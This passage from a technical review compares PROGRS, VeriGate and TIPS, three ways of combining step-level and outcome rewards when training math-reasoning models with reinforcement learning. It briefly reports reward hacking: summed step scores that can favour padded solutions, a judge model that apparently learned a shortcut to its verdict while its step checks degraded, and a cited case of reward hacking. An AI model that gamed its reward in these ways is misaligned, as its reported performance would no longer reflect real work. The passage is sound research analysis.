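| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% | 35.1% |
| PROGRS without step 3 | 67.8% | 54.0% | 30.8% |
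| PROGRS without the penalty for varying scores | 71.8% | 50.5% | 33.5% |

Without the subtraction in step 3, the PRM no longer helped on MATH and OlympiadBench. The subtraction changes the average update because it applies only to wrong attempts, and a bonus shared by all wrong attempts makes wrong answers more likely. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged, which would be true if the algorithm subtracted the same number from every attempt.

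The same asymmetry widens the reward gap between right and wrong attempts, because only right attempts keep a positive average bonus. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger outcome signal. To measure how much, one could train with the answer checker alone and a larger reward for correct answers.

Results were mixed with a 7-billion-parameter policy. PROGRS reached 81.5% on MATH, compared with 77.3% for the best outcome-only version, but 57.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 66.0%. The comparison doesn't account for the compute needed to run the PRM on every attempt.

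#### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, restrict the PRM further. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, their algorithm is plain GRPO with an answer checker. If all attempts are right, it does nothing. Only when every attempt is wrong does it turn to the PRM's step scores *r*_{i,k}, and it adds up the scores from each step onward:

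$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

The mean and standard deviation cover all the steps in the group.

Take again the group with two wrong answers, made up of the late-slip trace, with scores 1, 1, 0, and the trace that goes wrong at its second line, with scores 1, 0, 0:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late-slip trace, sum from this step on | 2 | 1 | 0 |
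| Late-slip trace, advantage | +1.79 | +0.45 | −0.89 |
| Other wrong trace, sum from this step on | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Other wrong trace, advantage | +0.45 | −0.89 | −0.89 |

With VeriGate, all the correct lines gain probability and all the false ones lose it. GRPO's process version penalised the correct first line of the second trace. VeriGate avoids this because it normalises after adding up the scores instead of before.

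Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if a policy finds a style that raises all the sums for a problem by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor. But adding extra steps changes the sums unevenly, raising those for the lines before the padding, so summed scores can still reward padding whenever the PRM is in use.

How often the PRM is in use depends on the policy. With eight attempts and a success rate of *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)⁸:

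| Success rate on the problem | Groups in which every attempt fails |
|---|---|
| 1% | 92% |
| 5% | 66% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 50% | 0.4% |

The method therefore phases out the step scores automatically as the policy improves. At the start of training, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy got no correct answer on 45.6% of the MATH problems. After one pass of ordinary GRPO, it still got none on 39.9%.

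Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improved average accuracy by about 20% for this policy and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks, which gives great weight to benchmarks with low starting scores. For the larger model, one more correct answer on AIME's 30 problems is a relative gain of 50%, which accounts for about 8 of the 12 percentage points. Average accuracy itself rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger one.

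The most informative comparison removes the rule about when to use the PRM. These are average accuracies for the smaller policy, for which GRPO with the answer checker alone averaged 24.8%:

| Use of the PRM | On every problem, replacing the answer checker | Only when every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| One combined score per attempt | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step-by-step credit | 21.7% | 27.8% |

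Step-by-step credit made a large difference when the PRM was the only source of reward. When the answer checker was applied first, step-by-step credit added only about a point. Most of the protection came from limiting when the PRM was used. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the outcome reward to every step score on all problems, with several weights, and found no consistent benefit. This method repeats the bonus for a right answer at each step, which may favour long solutions.

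VeriGate has to rely on its PRM for hard problems, where the PRM is least accurate. Agrawal and colleagues found that the PRM's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but many correct solutions to harder problems scored low. When they trained only on MATH problems that the policy had failed completely, VeriGate did much better than GRPO on general benchmarks, but the rate of correct answers on the hard problems themselves stayed close to zero. In theory, step rewards can help a model learn to solve problems it never solves, but the theory assumes accurate scores.

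Both methods rely on the answer checker's result. VeriGate gives full credit to a lucky trace, one that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, whenever another attempt in its group fails. PROGRS can give a sound trace a larger bonus than a lucky one if its PRM scores the sound one higher.

### Learning to judge steps from outcome labels

Step and outcome signals can also be combined within the grader. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* uses a method called TIPS to train judges to find wrong steps using only outcome rewards. The judge reads a solution, writes out its reasoning, labels each step and then predicts whether the solution is correct. It receives a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. GRPO applies the resulting advantage to the whole response, so it also reinforces the reasoning and step labels that led to a correct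 prediction.

With only 3,200 labelled solutions, this produced better error-finders than earlier methods did with far more data. The scores are averages on ProcessBench:

| Judge | Training labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, before training | none | 60.3 |
| The same model after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, before training | none | 63.8 |
| The same model after TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
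| The same model with implicit rewards | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | steps | 78.3 |

Outcome labels can therefore be enough to match or beat step labels, contrary to what the earlier outcome-trained graders suggested. This result depends on the model writing out its reasoning. When the researchers had the Instruct model output only labels, training raised its score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9.

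An inequality explains when this should work. Let *Z* be the judge's reasoning, *Y* the true step labels, *D* the true verdict and *R* what the judge has already worked out before it starts to write. If *P*_e is the judge's error rate on verdicts, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the amount of information the reasoning adds about the steps. This amount must be large if the verdict is hard to guess at first glance, the judge usually gets the verdict right, and the steps largely determine the verdict.

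The guarantee is limited, though, because a judge could satisfy the inequality by knowing that a solution contains an error without knowing where. A yes-or-no verdict contains at most one bit of information, so the right side can't exceed that. Locating the first error in a ten-step solution, or finding that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits.

This matches what happened to the judge based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose error-finding score eventually fell even though its verdicts had improved. The researchers suspect that it learned a shortcut to the verdict and left its step checks incomplete. They recommend stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start getting shorter, a rule that requires no step labels.

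The transfer was weaker for agents. On a test of finding the first bad action, the two 4-billion-parameter judges gained 2.5 and 5.4 points. An agent often fails because it skipped a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, so there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

The study tested the judges on finding errors and on choosing among finished answers, but did not use them to train a policy. Cheng and colleagues observed reward hacking despite a high ProcessBench score.

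### Rewards chosen by task or by problem

In published model reports, developers choose rewards by hand for each kind of task. DeepSeek-R1, Kevin and Search-R1 learned their tasks mainly from checks on results, while DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs mainly from a verifier's single score for each proof. None of them received its main reward step by step.

VeriGate comes closest to automating the choice, because it switches between the two rewards for each problem and updates the choice as the policy learns. Agrawal and colleagues suggest making the switch gradual, based on the answer checker's confidence or the problem's difficulty. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a simpler method for agents. It gives the outcome reward at the last step and weighted process rewards at the steps that earned them, so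 only the process rewards distinguish attempts with the same outcome.

Neither VeriGate nor PROGRS has results outside mathematics, and Agrawal and colleagues list code, tool use and long-term planning as untested. VeriGate's rule would not work for every task. If a program checked only the last line of a proof, every attempt would pass, and VeriGate would never use the step scores where they are most needed.
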